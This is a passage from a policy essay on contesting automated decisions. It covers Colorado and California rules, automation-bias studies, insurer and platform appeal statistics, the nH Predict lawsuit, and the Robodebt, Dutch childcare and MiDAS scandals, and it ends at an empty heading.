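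Business groups and consumer advocates want to change the rules in opposite directions. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, objects to the interim draft's test for whether software influenced a decision. The draft presumes influence if the output concerned the person, the decision-maker looked at it, and the outcome matched it. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, argues for the Chamber that this test confuses correlation with causation. A trained employee who independently reached the same conclusion as the software would trigger the presumption, so companies would have less reason to involve humans.

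The objection has some merit, but companies can rebut the presumption, for instance by showing that the employee independently reviewed substantial information. Without the presumption, the attorney general would have to prove what the employee was thinking, and only the company has the records.

The Chamber also wants companies to name categories of data sources instead of each source, because it considers tracing every upstream supplier unworkable. That may be true for a company with many vendors, but a job applicant who learns that her file came from "a data broker" doesn't know which broker to write to. The Chamber asks for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations. The attorney general has offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first, and Crenshaw replies that such a statement would not bind later enforcement. Law360's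 *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that technology and banking groups raised the same concern at the hearing.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), the Consumer Federation of America, and the children's advocacy group Fairplay filed joint comments on the proposed rules. They consider the rules a positive step but argue that several provisions would let companies evade their responsibility to Coloradans. In July, before the first draft of the rules, EPIC and its partners had urged the attorney general to close loopholes in the act itself.

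### California's opt-out or appeal

California's rules on automated decisions, which the California Privacy Protection Agency adopted in 2025, start on the same day as Colorado's act. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) compares the two states in *A view from DC*, written for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

California's rules cover fewer companies and fewer systems than Colorado's. A business is covered only if it has annual revenue above roughly $28 million, handles the data of at least 100,000 consumers or households a year, or earns more than half its revenue from selling or sharing personal information. Colorado has no such thresholds and includes nonprofits. California also covers only software that replaces human decision-making. A system is exempt if a human knows how to interpret its output, analyses that output with other relevant information, and has the authority to change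 the decision. ZwillGen notes that Colorado has no blanket exclusion of this kind.

Where California's rules do apply, people can act earlier. Before a business uses the software, it must send people a notice that explains how the software works and what will happen if they refuse it. The business must either let them opt out and use another process, or offer an appeal to a human who can overturn the decision. So the business chooses whether an applicant can avoid the software or only challenge its result.

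Employers and colleges don't have to offer either if they use the software solely to assess an applicant's ability to perform, and it works for that purpose without unlawfully discriminating. A rejected applicant can't easily check whether the software meets those conditions. That leaves employers, through their own testing, or the authorities to find out when the exception doesn't apply.

| | EU | UK | Colorado, from 2027 | California, from 2027 |
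|---|---|---|---|---|
| May software make serious decisions alone? | Only under an exception | Usually, except with sensitive data | Yes, with notice | Yes, with prior notice |
| Does meaningful human involvement take the decision outside the rules? | Generally | Yes | Not automatically | Yes |
| What can the person request? | Human intervention and a chance to contest | The same | Correction, and human review if commercially reasonable | An opt-out or a human appeal, with exceptions |
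| Who enforces? | Regulators, and individuals in court | Regulator, and individuals in court | Attorney general only | Privacy agency and attorney general |

### Whether human reviewers correct the software

All four legal systems rely on a human to catch the software's errors. The reviewer needs information that the software lacked or misread, the authority to overrule it, and time. Colorado's act covers the first two fairly well, but its definition of human review does not mention time. It requires a trained reviewer who can override the decision, considers the available primary evidence, understands the system's limitations and "does not default to the system output".

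A reviewer who has too little time may sign off on an automated decision without examining it. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023), an investigation by Rucker, Miller and Armstrong for ProPublica, described a program at the health insurer Cigna that flagged claims for doctors to reject in batches. Over two months in 2022, doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the article and said that the process sped up payment for routine care. The doctors had the training and authority to decide otherwise, but 1.2 seconds is not enough time to read a medical file.

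Experiments suggest that training and authority are not enough even when reviewers do look. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to classify, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at all levels of experience chose the correct category about 80 percent of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced chose correctly in only 20 percent of cases and the most experienced in 45 percent.

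Hiring experiments have had similar results. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson and colleagues asked 528 people to choose job candidates with the help of simulated AI recommendations. Without recommendations, or with unbiased ones, participants chose candidates of different races at about equal rates. When the recommendations strongly favoured one race, participants followed them up to about 90 percent of the time. The participants took part online and had no stake in the result, so professional recruiters might be more careful.

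In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul and colleagues (2024) had about 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with an AI system's advice. The professionals were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as one designed to be fair. In interviews, they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness, which is a concern for any review a company runs itself.

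*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines a real case in which reviewers did much better. Staff at a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, used a program that scored the risk to children in reported families. A technical fault made it display some wrong scores for a time. The staff did not know about the fault, but they followed the recommendation less often when the displayed score was wrong. They could use the caller's account and the family's records to form a view independent of the score. The county had not planned this as an experiment, and the staff did not catch every error, but the case shows that people can resist a wrong score when they have other evidence.

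The order in which reviewers see information also matters. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (2024), Agudo and colleagues had participants judge defendants in invented criminal cases, with advice from a supposed AI system. Wrong advice misled participants more when they saw it before making their own judgement than when they saw it afterwards. A company could apply this cheaply by showing its reviewer the application and the person's objection before the software's score. The August draft of Colorado's rules keeps software from assisting in the review but does not hide the original score.

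Most of these experiments tested people who check every decision before it takes effect. A reviewer who handles a complaint knows that someone disputes the result and may have new documents, so reviews on request could well catch more errors. But this advantage depends on the quality of the complaint. A person who can explain exactly what went wrong gives the reviewer information to weigh against the score, as the callers did in Allegheny County. Someone who says only that the decision is unfair leaves the reviewer with little except the software's output.

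How often reviewers agree with the software does not show whether they are doing their job. Suppose 5 of every 100 refusals a program issues are wrong. A perfect reviewer would overturn those 5 and agree with the other 95, but a careless reviewer who overturned 5 at random would also agree with 95. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) is therefore right, in its July 2026 comments, that frequent agreement does not prove a lack of independent judgement. But the evidence of real involvement it proposes, such as documented procedures, training programmes and the ability to override the software, would not distinguish between the two reviewers either. A regulator could do so with the radiologists' test, by putting cases with known errors into the reviewers' queue and counting how many they correct.

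## How often decisions are appealed, and what happens then

American health insurers and the largest online platforms in the European Union have to report how many of their decisions people challenge and how many of those they reverse. Both make millions of decisions with a good deal of help from software, so their counts cover far more people than any court case or experiment.

### Denials by American health insurers

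Medicare is the US public health insurance programme for older people and some younger people with disabilities. In 2024, about 33 million of its members had Medicare Advantage plans, which private insurers run. Nearly all of these members need the insurer's approval, called *prior authorisation*, before they receive some services, such as chemotherapy or a stay in a nursing facility.

*Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF, reports that insurers decided 52.8 million requests in 2024. They denied 4.1 million, or 7.7 percent, in full or in part (for example, by approving only 10 of 14 therapy sessions). Patients and their doctors appealed 11.5 percent of the denials. Insurers handle the first appeal themselves, and they overturned 80.7 percent of the appealed denials at least partly.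 So out of every 1,000 denials, 885 were not appealed, 93 were at least partly overturned on appeal, and 22 were upheld.

The insurers' data combine denials by people with denials by software, so 80.7 percent is not an error rate for AI.

Comparisons between insurers also need care. UnitedHealth denied 12.8 percent of requests and Elevance only 4.2 percent, but Elevance's members had to ask three times as often, so both companies issued about 13 denials per 100 members. Appeal outcomes differ between their competitors too, with Centene overturning 95.5 percent of appealed denials and Kaiser 51 percent.

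Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, requires prior authorisation for only a few services. In 2022 patients and providers appealed 6.4 percent of its denials and won 28.7 percent of those appeals. The services include eyelid surgery and Botox injections, which people often want for cosmetic reasons, so more of these denials may have been justified.

People appeal far less often when the dispute is over a bill for treatment they have already had. KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) covers plans people buy for themselves through the federal website HealthCare.gov. Insurers denied about 85 million in-network claims, or 19 percent. Patients appealed at least 262,982 of these denials, about 0.3 percent. KFF reports that insurers upheld 66 percent of the denials that were appealed, but its printed counts give 63 percent, so patients won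 between 34 and 37 percent of their appeals. They took at least 5,881 cases to an independent reviewer, about one for every 14,000 denials.

Many of these denials probably never affected the patient. Administrative problems, such as a duplicate claim or missing information, made up 25 percent of the reasons that insurers gave, and lack of medical necessity only 5 percent. If a hospital files a new claim instead of resubmitting the old one, and the insurer pays, the original still counts as denied. But when an insurer refuses prior authorisation, the patient may go without care until someone gets the refusal reversed, and her doctor has a reason to help.

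### The lawsuit over nH Predict

Far more extreme figures come from a lawsuit against UnitedHealth. Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, fractured his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth's insurance company, UnitedHealthcare, paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped. His family disagreed and paid for nearly a year of care themselves, until he died. In November 2023 his estate and another family sued in federal court in Minnesota. Payerchin reported at the time, in *UnitedHealthcare used AI to deny patients’ health insurance coverage, lawsuit says*, that the class could include thousands of people in 21 states.

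The families blame nH Predict, a program from UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth. It compares a new patient with a database of about six million others and estimates how many days of care the patient should need. UnitedHealth has said the tool is a guide and does not decide coverage. But *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026) describes internal documents that set a 2023 target of keeping patients' stays within 1 percent of the program's projection. Employees who missed the target risked discipline, so a reviewer would have a strong personal reason not to disagree with the software, despite having the formal authority to do so.

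According to the complaint, about 0.2 percent of patients appealed, and about 90 percent of those appeals succeeded. The families allege that UnitedHealth knew this and relied on the other patients not appealing. The 0.2 percent is a share of patients, so it is hard to compare with KFF's 11.5 percent, which is a share of denied requests for every kind of service.

By late September 2026, according to Potter, a critic of the insurance industry, the case had survived a major challenge and UnitedHealth had been forced to turn over internal information. Humana, which also used nH Predict, faces a similar suit. If that information includes the files of patients who never appealed, the families' lawyers could examine decisions that the appeal figures leave out.

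Social media posts about the case often say the program has a "90 percent error rate". That would be true only if the patients who did not appeal had been wronged as often as the few who did.

### How many denials are wrong

Let $a$ be the share of denials that people appeal, $o$ the overturn rate, and $u$ the share of unappealed denials that were wrong. Suppose for the moment that every overturned denial was wrong and every upheld one was right. Then the wrongful share of all denials, $w$, is:

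$$w = a \times o + (1 - a) \times u$$

Insurers publish $a$ and $o$, but nobody routinely measures $u$. If every unappealed denial was right, $u$ is zero and $w$ equals $a \times o$. For Medicare Advantage in 2024, that is 0.115 × 0.807, or 9.3 percent. If unappealed denials were wrong as often as appealed ones, $u$ and $w$ both equal $o$, which is 80.7 percent. The table includes values in between.

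| Share of unappealed denials that were wrong | Wrongful share of all denials | Number of wrongful denials |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.3% | 0.4 million |
| 10% | 18.1% | 0.7 million |
| 20% | 27.0% | 1.1 million |
| 40% | 44.7% | 1.8 million |
| 80.7% | 80.7% | 3.3 million |

The range gets wider as fewer people appeal. For HealthCare.gov plans it runs from 0.1 percent to about 34 percent, and for nH Predict, by the families' own figures, from 0.2 to 90 percent. When very few people appeal, even a very high overturn rate gives almost no information about the denials that nobody appealed, though the combination sounds damning.

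The true share of Medicare Advantage refusals that were wrong is probably well inside the range of 9.3 to 80.7 percent. It would be as low as 9.3 percent only if no one who was wrongly refused gave up, which is unlikely because these patients are elderly and many are seriously ill. For the share to reach 80.7 percent, the appealed refusals would have to be a random sample of all refusals, but doctors know which refusals they can get overturned and seldom spend time on hopeless appeals.

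If doctors pick the strongest cases, unappealed denials are wrong less often than appealed ones. But selection can also have the opposite effect. The patients with the clearest need may be too ill to appeal, or may die before anyone appeals for them. A hospital that routinely appeals every expensive refusal adds weak cases to the pool. Some obvious mistakes also never become appeals, because a receptionist calls the insurer and gets them fixed. If these effects were strong enough, unappealed denials would be wrong more often than appealed ones, and the share of all denials that are wrong could exceed the overturn rate.

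KFF's figures for traditional Medicare do not consistently show that success rates fall as more denials are appealed. For medical equipment such as powered wheelchairs, people appealed 1.5 percent of denials in 2022 and won 63.9 percent of the appeals. For ambulance journeys, they appealed 19.6 percent and won 26.3 percent. This difference would fit a pattern in which people appeal the strongest cases first. But for hospital outpatient services, they appealed only 6.6 percent and won 22.2 percent, which does not fit that pattern. Success rates may differ because justified denials are more common for some services than for others.

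Not every overturned denial was wrong when it was made. A doctor may have left a scan or a treatment history out of the original request and supplied it with the appeal, in which case the insurer was right to refuse at first and then to reverse its decision. KFF says that missing documents could explain some of the reversals, but the data do not show how many. An insurer may also give in because a claim is too small to be worth arguing over. Some of the 22 denials per 1,000 that insurers upheld on appeal were probably wrong, since the insurers were reviewing their own decisions.

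Members of Congress have proposed penalizing insurers that lose too many appeals. But insurers decide the first appeals themselves, so they could avoid the penalty by upholding more denials, which would be worse for patients. Since January 2026, insurers have had to publish the shares of requests that they approve, deny, and approve after appeal. These figures will help people compare plans, but they cover only $a$ and $o$.

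### A random sample of denials

To measure how often denials are wrong, independent experts have to review a random sample of them, whether or not anyone appealed. The inspector general of the US health department did this in *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns About Beneficiary Access to Medically Necessary Care* (2022), using 250 prior authorisation denials that 15 of the largest Medicare Advantage insurers issued in the first week of June 2019. The investigators estimated that 13 percent of the denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules and should have been approved.

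That is much nearer the bottom of the range than the top. In 2019 patients and doctors appealed 7.5 percent of denials and won just over 80 percent of those appeals, so about 6 percent of all denials were overturned. If all of the overturned denials were wrong, the remaining 7 percentage points of wrongful denials were among those that were not overturned. About 8 percent of unappealed denials would then have been wrong, a tenth of the rate among appealed ones. This suggests that people mostly appeal when they have a good case, and that a 90 percent overturn rate is a very poor guide to how often an insurer errs.

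A small error rate still affects many patients. If 13 percent of denials were also wrong in 2024, insurers wrongly denied about 530,000 requests that year. Appeals reversed 380,000 denials, so at least 150,000 wrongful denials stood, and more if some reversals were due to new documents rather than insurer error.

The share of denials that people appealed rose from 7.5 percent in 2019 to 11.5 percent in 2024, and the overturn rate stayed above 80 percent throughout. If people had already been appealing nearly all the strong cases in 2019, the additional appeals should have been weaker and the overturn rate should have dropped. The continued high rate suggests that many strong cases went unappealed in 2019, as the inspector general's estimate also implies.

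The comparison is rough because the sample was small, covered one week and a group of large insurers, and dates from before the government tightened the rules on denials in 2023. The reviewers also applied Medicare's coverage rules, but an appeal can succeed for other reasons. The 13 percent, like KFF's counts, includes denials by people as well as by software, so a program that cuts off rehabilitation on a projected date could be wrong much more often than the average.

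### Complaints to online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) makes it easier to complain about an online platform than about a health insurer. When a platform removes a post, limits its reach or suspends an account, it must send the user a *statement of reasons* without being asked, according to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*. The statement must also include the user's options for redress. Users can complain to the platform for free and, if that fails, go to an independent dispute body or to court.

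The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users had challenged 165 million decisions through platforms' internal systems by February 2026. The platforms reversed 30 percent of them, nearly 50 million.

The reversal rate was higher in the second half of 2025. The blog post *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* adds up the first reports in a common format, which the largest platforms and search engines had to publish in February 2026. These services reversed 17.7 million of the 45.3 million complaints with a known outcome, or 39.1 percent. Google Search received another 17.8 million complaints but did not report how it decided them.

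| Service | Complaints, July to December 2025 | Share reversed, at least partly |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 15.4 million | 46.2% |
| YouTube | 7.0 million | 9.6% |
| Google Shopping | 2.3 million | 90.3% |
| SHEIN | 0.5 million | 93.5% |
| Amazon | 0.4 million | 67.1% |
| Snapchat | 0.1 million | 11.8% |

YouTube may reverse so few decisions because its original decisions were good, because its reviewers rarely change their minds, or because its users appeal almost any decision. The table doesn't show which of these reasons applies. Some reviewers may also have little new information to consider. Slaughter and May report the Commission's preliminary finding that Facebook and Instagram users cannot add explanations or evidence to their appeals, which would leave the reviewer with only the original post. Meta denies that it is breaching the DSA.

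Social Media Today reports that TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the EU in the first half of 2026, 94.1 percent of them without human review. TikTok had 3,738 human moderators for the region, down from 6,354 in an October 2024 report.

For other platforms the share is harder to establish. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examined 630 million statements of reasons that eight platforms sent to a public EU database for the second half of 2025. TikTok labelled 91 percent of its decisions as fully automated. Facebook and Instagram labelled none that way, although their own reports describe extensive automated moderation. X labelled practically all of its decisions as manual yet made them on the day the content appeared, which the researchers consider implausible. With records like these, nobody can reliably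 compare how often platforms reverse automated and human decisions.

Even the number of decisions is uncertain. TikTok sent 169 million statements to the database, but its report lists 259 million actions taken on its own initiative under its terms and conditions. TikTok received 15.4 million complaints, a use rate of 9 percent based on the first total or 6 percent based on the second. Both rates are approximate because some complaints concern earlier decisions, and others concern posts that TikTok declined to remove after a user reported them.

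Social Media Today quotes TikTok as saying that 97.6 percent of its automated enforcement decisions in the second half of 2025 were "confirmed as being correct". Yet TikTok reversed 46.2 percent of the decisions that users challenged. Both figures can be accurate if users are much more likely to challenge wrong decisions than correct ones.

But the match is suspiciously close. TikTok reversed about 7.1 million decisions on complaint, which is 2.8 percent of the 259 million. Unless many of those reversals did not correct errors, or concerned other kinds of decision, hardly any mistakes can be left among the hundreds of millions of decisions that nobody challenged. The 97.6 percent figure is evidence about those unchallenged decisions if reviewers checked a random sample. If TikTok instead counted every decision as correct unless a user got it reversed, the figure only reflects the outcomes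 of complaints. Outsiders cannot check whether the decisions were correct, because the public database contains facts about the decisions but not the posts themselves.

### Taking a platform to an outside body

Very few users turn to an independent body when a platform rejects their complaint. In the second half of 2025, users took 14,989 disputes to these bodies, about one for every 3,000 internal complaints that platforms decided. The bodies ruled on 7,770 disputes in that period and found against the platform in 85.5 percent of them.

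Most of this high rate seems to come from platforms not taking part. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, reviews reports from five of the nine certified bodies. One of these, Appeals Centre Europe, could not see the disputed content in more than 7,000 cases and issued default decisions. It could review the content in about 3,000 other cases, and sided with the user in 59 percent of them. If every default went to the user, the combined rate would be 88 percent, close to the overall figure. User Rights, a body in Berlin where two of the article's authors work, decided 66 percent of its disputes over restricted content on the ground that information was missing, nearly always for the user.

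The remaining 59 percent is still a high rate for decisions that most users had already asked the platform to reconsider. But only a tiny, persistent minority of users get this far, so the rate can't be applied to all rejected complaints. The bodies also turn away many cases. User Rights received 8,749 and declared 4,281 of them inadmissible, about half of those because the dispute fell outside the DSA's rules.

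People with suspended accounts have particular trouble getting a real review. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers disputes over six platforms in the year to March 2026. Appeals Centre Europe says platforms were "unable or unwilling" to provide the content it needed in the vast majority of disputes about suspensions.

Users who complain to a platform and then win before one of these bodies often still do not get their posts back, because platforms have to engage with the bodies in good faith but are not bound by their decisions. By User Rights' count, the final treatment of the content matched its recommendation in almost 90 percent of cases at TikTok and around 13 percent at Meta. Users got what they had asked for in 69 percent of cases against TikTok, 53 percent against LinkedIn and fewer than 7 percent against Meta's platforms.

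### Whether silence means acceptance

Insurers and platforms can reply that most people don't appeal because they accept the decision, and for many decisions this is surely right. Few people care whether a platform restores a joke they posted last week, and a patient has no reason to contest the rejection of a duplicate bill. TikTok's users receive a notice and can complain for free, yet they contest fewer than one in ten decisions.

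The reply works less well for health insurance, where many people don't know they can appeal. A 2023 KFF survey found that 40 percent of insured adults believed they had a legal right to appeal to a government agency or an independent medical expert, while 51 percent were unsure and 9 percent thought they had no such right. Among people with marketplace plans, only 34 percent knew. People who think a decision is final can hardly be said to accept it. Among insured adults who had had a problem with their insurance in the past year, one in ten had filed a formal appeal, though some of the others may have had problems that an appeal could not fix.

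Some platform users may also avoid complaining because it carries a risk. The DSA lets platforms temporarily stop processing complaints from people who frequently file "manifestly unfounded" ones. According to *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, the largest platforms used this power about 1.65 million times in the second half of 2025, including 1.52 million times by YouTube. These suspensions protect reviewers from spam, but they may also discourage a user whose first complaint was weak from filing a better one.

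The counts show that insurers reversed about 380,000 prior authorisation denials in 2024 after somebody appealed. They also show that without those appeals, most of the patients would have had to pay for the care themselves or go without it. The counts can't show how many of the other 3.6 million denials patients accepted, or how many they would have overturned on appeal. They also don't show who the patients who didn't appeal were, or whether a lack of money, illness or limited schooling prevented them from appealing.

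Each year, an insurer could choose a few hundred unappealed denials at random, pay outside doctors to review the files, and ask the patients whether they had known they could appeal and why they had not. The cost would be modest, since the inspector general's estimate required only 250 files, while insurers issue 4.1 million denials a year.

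## Who does not invoke, and why

Published counts of appeals do not show who did not appeal, so researchers have surveyed patients, matched denied claims to household income, and compared complaints with lists of known victims. These studies mostly find that poorer people invoke their rights less often, but the gap varies a lot, and in some studies it disappears or reverses.

### Insurance denials and medical bills

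For *Rationing by Inconvenience*, Yaver (2024) surveyed 1,340 American adults about health insurers' denials and interviewed 110 patients, doctors and former insurance executives. Less affluent people appealed significantly less often. Scholars Strategy Network's *How Health Insurance Denials Induce Administrative Burdens, and How to Fix It* reports that the likelihood of appealing fell by 3 percentage points for every $25,000 less in household income. People who underestimated their chances of success also appealed less, although just over half of the appeals succeeded.

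Insurers' records show a similar income gap. Michal Horný and colleagues examined 51,299 denied claims from privately insured adults between 2017 and 2019. According to UMass Amherst's *Low-income Patients Experience Greatest Financial Burden From Health Insurance Claim Denials*, claims from households earning under $50,000 were the least likely to be contested, but education made no difference.

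The records do not show whether the patient or the clinic contested a denial, so part of the gap may come from where poor people get their care. *Variation in medical claim denials* (Weinreb and Landon, 2026) found that insurers initially denied 13.6 percent of professional claims from safety-net providers, which treat many poor patients, and 9.2 percent from other providers. Many providers lack the staff to resubmit denied claims, and *Health Insurance Claim Denials* (Horný and Hoagland, 2026) notes that the work then falls on the patient.

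*Unforeseen Health Care Bills and Coverage Denials by Health Insurers* (Gupta and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 survey of insured adults under 65 by the Commonwealth Fund, a health research foundation. The survey found no clear income gap in who challenged a bill they thought their insurance should have covered. The share was 46 percent in the poorest group, 42 percent in the middle and 48 percent in the richest. However, the groups had different reasons for doing nothing. Among those who didn't challenge the bill, 58 percent of the poorest and 45 percent of the richest were unsure they had the right. The richest were about twice as likely as the poorest to say they had no time or that the amount was too small to bother with. Income groups can therefore challenge bills at similar rates but differ in how freely they chose whether to do so.

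Evidence on education is mixed. Duffy, Frasco and Trish (2024), in *Disparate Patient Advocacy When Facing Unaffordable and Problematic Medical Bills*, surveyed 1,135 people, of whom 203 had received a medical bill they disputed or could not afford. About 61 percent of those 203 contacted the billing office. The estimated probability of doing so was 20 percent for people without a high school diploma and above 60 percent for everyone else, but the 20 percent estimate is based on seven people. Of those who did not contact the office, 86 percent thought it would not change the bill. Yet 25 of the 37 people who contacted the office about a suspected mistake got the bill corrected.

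### Complaints and data rights

Complaint figures can mislead unless researchers know how many people had something to complain about. Raval (2018), in *Whose Voice Do We Hear in the Marketplace?*, solved this by using the authorities' customer lists from nine American fraud cases. After controlling for income, education and other characteristics, Raval found that complaints per victim fell by 61 percent as an area's share of Black residents rose from zero to 100 percent. The equivalent fall for Hispanic residents was 43 percent. Complaints per resident would have hidden the gap for Black areas. They were slightly higher in heavily Black areas than in areas with few Black residents, but Raval estimated that heavily Black areas had more than three times as many victims per resident.

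Studies that count complaints per resident disagree about income. *Which Communities Complain to Policymakers?* (Raval, 2019) found more complaints from richer and better-educated areas. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB, 2021) found that poorer areas complained more about credit reporting. People in poorer areas may encounter more errors in their credit files, so the CFPB's finding doesn't show that they are more willing to complain.

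People who complain equally often may not get equal results. A study by Haendler and Heimer, whose abstract Public Citizen reproduces, found that rich and poor areas filed equal shares of complaints to the CFPB. Complaints from low-income and African American areas were 30 percent less likely to end with money back, and neither the products nor the quality of the complaints explained the difference. The gap barely existed under the Obama administration and grew under Trump's, which the researchers attribute partly to companies expecting a more lenient regulator.

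Age seems to matter a great deal in who invokes data rights. In Cisco's 2023 survey, 42 percent of people aged 18 to 24 had made an access request, compared with 6 percent of those aged 75 and over. Income matters too, at least for English health records, where people in richer areas opt out more.

Welfare appeals rarely allow a comparison between rich and poor, because most claimants have little money. But three welfare scandals show what happens to people on low incomes when a large share of them have good grounds to object.

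### Robodebt

From 2016, Australia's welfare agency, Centrelink, used software to compare the fortnightly earnings people reported with their annual income in tax records. If the figures differed and the person could not explain why, the software spread the annual income evenly over 26 fortnights and calculated a debt from the average. Suppose a woman earned 26,000 Australian dollars in six months and claimed benefits for the rest of the year. The software would treat her as having earned 1,000 dollars in every fortnight, including those in which she had truthfully reported no earnings.

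The Robodebt scheme had more than 400,000 victims, according to SBS News' *Victims of Robodebt scheme say they feel 'vindicated' by report findings*. The Royal Commission into the scheme counted 424 cases in which a tribunal rejected the use of averaging, according to the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*. That is about one case for every thousand victims. The number who contested their debts was higher, since many only asked Centrelink for an internal review.

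To disprove a debt, people often had to find payslips several years old. Early letters left out the dedicated helpline's number and did not explain the averaging, so recipients had little reason to suspect that the method was wrong.

On 8 March 2017, tribunal member Terry Carney issued the first of five decisions explaining why the debts were unlawful. The government neither appealed nor changed its method. The Canberra Times reports that an appeal would have made the cases public. The people who won had their own debts corrected, but without an appeal, others in the same position did not hear about the rulings.

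A test case finally ended the practice. Victoria Legal Aid sued on behalf of Deanna Amato, and in November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that her debt was unlawful. The government stopped relying on averaging alone and later agreed to refunds. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, several of which aim to stop officials from ignoring tribunal decisions.

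The software did only simple arithmetic. Officials chose to treat an average as proof of a debt, though government lawyers had warned in 2014 that this did not fit the law. Automation made the harm much larger because the agency no longer needed staff to check each case with employers before it demanded money.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning model to score childcare benefit claims for the risk of error or fraud. One of its risk factors was not having Dutch nationality. Officials examined the claims with the highest scores but received no explanation of why a score was high. Investigators also targeted families without using the model, for example because they suspected the family's childcare agency of fraud.

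About 70,000 parents have applied for compensation, and the government has recognised more than 40,000 of them as victims. Many had received demands for tens of thousands of euros.

There seems to be no reliable count of the parents who appealed at the time, but those who did had little chance of winning. The tax authority reclaimed a whole year's benefit over small faults, such as a missing signature or a parent's failure to pay her full share of the costs. The Council of State, the highest court for these disputes, upheld this all-or-nothing approach until October 2019.

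Parents often could not find out what they had done wrong, and the authority withheld documents from some who went to court. It also labelled many parents deliberate or grossly negligent offenders, which barred them from an ordinary payment plan.

The lawyer Eva González Pérez pursued the cases of families who had used one childcare agency. Journalists at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws and two members of parliament then forced the authority to reveal more. A parliamentary inquiry condemned the treatment of the parents in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month.

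The model influenced whom officials examined, and its use of nationality was discriminatory. But the ruinous demands came from how officials and judges read the law, and families picked at random would have faced the same demands. A better appeal form would have helped few parents while the highest court supported the authority.

### Michigan's MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. The program compared benefit claims with employers' records. When the two differed, it sent claimants a questionnaire, often through an online account they no longer used. If they did not reply within ten days, the program could record fraud without anyone reviewing the case. The agency then demanded repayment of the benefits plus a penalty of four times that amount, and seized wages and tax refunds to collect.

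By August 2015, the software alone had made 40,195 findings of fraud, and the state later judged 85 percent of them wrong. Staff had some involvement in another 22,589 findings, of which 44 percent were wrong. In total, the agency falsely accused people in about 44,000 cases.

There is no reliable count of appeals here either. Many people learned of the fraud accusation only when the agency took their money, and by then the 30 days for an appeal had often passed. The program could also reopen claims from up to six years earlier. Michigan provided free advocates for unemployment appeals, but not for people accused of fraud.

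Lawyers and a trade union sued in federal court in April 2015, and the agency stopped making fully automated fraud findings later that year. Former claimants sought damages in a separate case, *Bauserman*, which settled for $20 million, according to Stewart.

MiDAS contributed more to the harm than the Australian or Dutch software because it made the accusation itself. The error rates give only a rough idea of its effect, since staff may have handled different kinds of cases. But nearly half of the findings with human involvement were also wrong. Legislators set the fourfold penalty, and officials decided to treat silence as evidence of fraud.

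### What keeps people from contesting

Deadlines are hardest on people who do not receive or understand a notice. Benefit claimants often move home and change jobs, so they are more likely to miss a letter and less likely to have old payslips. In *Understanding Contestability on the Margins*, Karusala, Upadhyay and colleagues (2024) interviewed housing applicants, their helpers and officials near Boston, and people seeking land deeds near Chennai, India. The American applicants generally had ten days to answer a letter from the housing authority. Neither place used algorithms for these decisions, so algorithms can't have caused the difficulties.

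Collecting a debt while a person is disputing it can force them to give up the dispute. In focus groups for the Commonwealth Fund's *How Health Insurance Coverage Denials Affect Americans*, some patients said their clinic had threatened to send their bills to debt collectors while they waited for the insurer to decide an appeal. A man in his thirties paid for his lab tests because he was worried about his credit score. Centrelink also initially expected people to start repaying debts they were disputing.

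Some people fear that complaining will make things worse. Helpers near Boston told Karusala and colleagues that immigrants, people with limited English and people with cognitive impairments could see an appeal as risky. One woman from El Salvador did not want to "stir up trouble" in a country that had let her stay. In an Indian village, residents said a local leader had pushed them down the housing list because they had not supported him in an election.

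The same Salvadoran woman had won an appeal over her place in the housing queue. Her case manager understood the refusal and guided her through the process, but she still did not know why the authority had turned her down. Having a helper mattered more for her than having an explanation. Case managers and legal aid lawyers can take on only so many clients, though, so a right that works mainly with their help will reach only some of the people who need it.

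Officials can also protect a faulty system by conceding to the few people who challenge it. Before Amato's case, Centrelink cancelled Madeleine Masterton's debt after she sued, so the court never ruled on whether averaging was lawful. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) uses Robodebt to argue that a right to contest should be "the last line of defence", because individual victories left the scheme in place for everyone else.

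People affected by a system may want to dispute more than their own result. In *Understanding Frontline Workers' and Unhoused Individuals' Perspectives on AI Used in Homeless Services* (2023), Kuo and colleagues used comic strips to explain an American county's housing algorithm to homeless people and to staff who worked with it. Participants questioned the system's purpose and the data it relied on, neither of which an appeal against one person's score would normally address.

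### Other explanations for the gap

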